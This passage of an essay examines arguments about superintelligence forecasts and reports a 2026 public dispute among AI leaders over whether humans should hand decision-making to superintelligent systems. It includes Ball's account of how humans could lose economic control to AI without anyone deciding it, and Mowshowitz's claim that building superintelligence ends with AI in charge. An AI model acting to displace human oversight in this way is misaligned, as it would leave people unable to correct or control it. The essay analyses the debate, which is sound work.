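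This makes sense as advice to a political movement, because few people would devote their lives to a growth rate. But Chu also says he finds it very difficult to put value into the concept as people usually define it, which suggests that the usual definition does not already contain any value. He is recommending that people add a value premise. His own premise is that humanity is a transitional species, and that trying to maximise human happiness goes against the "will" of the universe. Even if the universe did have a direction, someone could still ask why we should help it along, because an outcome can be inevitable without being a goal we should pursue.

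A better argument against separating the prediction from the hopes starts from Chalmers's defeaters. Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends partly on whether people want one, so a forecaster has to describe human values. But the forecaster does not have to share them. A pollster can predict that voters will choose a candidate the pollster dislikes. Likewise, someone who dreads superintelligence may expect it because other people are eager to build it.

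Critics can also say that people could accept the prediction without the hopes but rarely do, because those who write about an intelligence explosion nearly always have strong feelings about it. This is probably true, since few people spend years on a forecast that doesn't matter to them. But for many of them the strongest feeling is dread rather than hope.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

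In the autumn of 2026, leading people in AI argued publicly about whether humans should let superintelligent machines make their decisions. Most of them expected such machines soon, but they disagreed about what people should do in response and, to some extent, what people could do.

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on long-term futures, began the argument with a lecture at Harvard on October 22. He attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" in the AI industry, that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

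In the version he published as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not the company's, Ball explains how humans might lose control of the economy. If a company's AI systems can do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people can, and human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happens throughout the economy, humans lose control of it without anybody having decided that they should. Ball allows that people might do very well out of this if the machines cared about them, but he still opposes it.

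If the outcome were inevitable, Ball could still call it bad, because people can regret what they cannot avoid, as most of us regret death. But he has to show that it is avoidable before he can ask anyone to avoid it, since it makes little sense to say that people ought to prevent something they cannot prevent.

Ball also needs a reason for calling it bad. He calls his attitude "human chauvinism", and argues that humans are justified in continuing to control civilisation because they built it. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, published in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, accepts his conclusion but finds his reason inadequate because he doesn't explain what makes human life valuable. The criticism is fair, since descendants of a city's founders don't usually have a permanent right to govern it. Ball needs to explain why this case is different, and measurements of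 AI progress can't provide that explanation.

The argument became a dispute between companies on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, it is logical for people to drive far less. This is a small example of Hume's gap, because the statistics show which choice would save more lives, but the conclusion also assumes that saving those lives matters more than whatever people would lose by driving less. That assumption seems reasonable for cars, but a similar one is much less obvious when people would be handing over the powers of a parliament.

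Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. He compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have always claimed that it makes better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, a society should not trade away its legitimacy or its right to govern itself for safety or efficiency. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI complete a task such as designing a drug, which he often favours. His earlier remarks fit this distinction fairly well, though not perfectly. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he had said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety were at stake, but Mills also quotes him as saying that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

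The leaders agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that this resembles Amodei's stated view. The clearest conflict of values is therefore between all three leaders and the unnamed employees in Mills's report, who would welcome a handover if it were safe. Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

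People oppose a handover for very different reasons. Amodei appeals to political legitimacy and Ball to human history. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives dominion over the Earth to humanity and, in Moore's words, "not to robots, not to agents". An atheist could reject Moore's reason and accept Amodei's, but this disagreement wouldn't require anyone to change the dates in the forecast.

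In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It proposes limits on how far machines may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety improves. Kurzweil also expects superintelligence, but he would see little reason for such limits because he wants people to merge with the machines. Elon Musk seems to combine both attitudes. He has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and he supports connecting brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

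OpenAI and Zvi Mowshowitz both want humans to stay in control, but they disagree about whether that is possible if anyone builds superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that every plan he knows of for building it either ends with AI in charge, leads to something worse, or is too unstable to last. The only alternative he can find is not to build it. If he is right, people who share OpenAI's stated values should oppose superintelligence altogether, while people who would be content with wise machines in charge need not.
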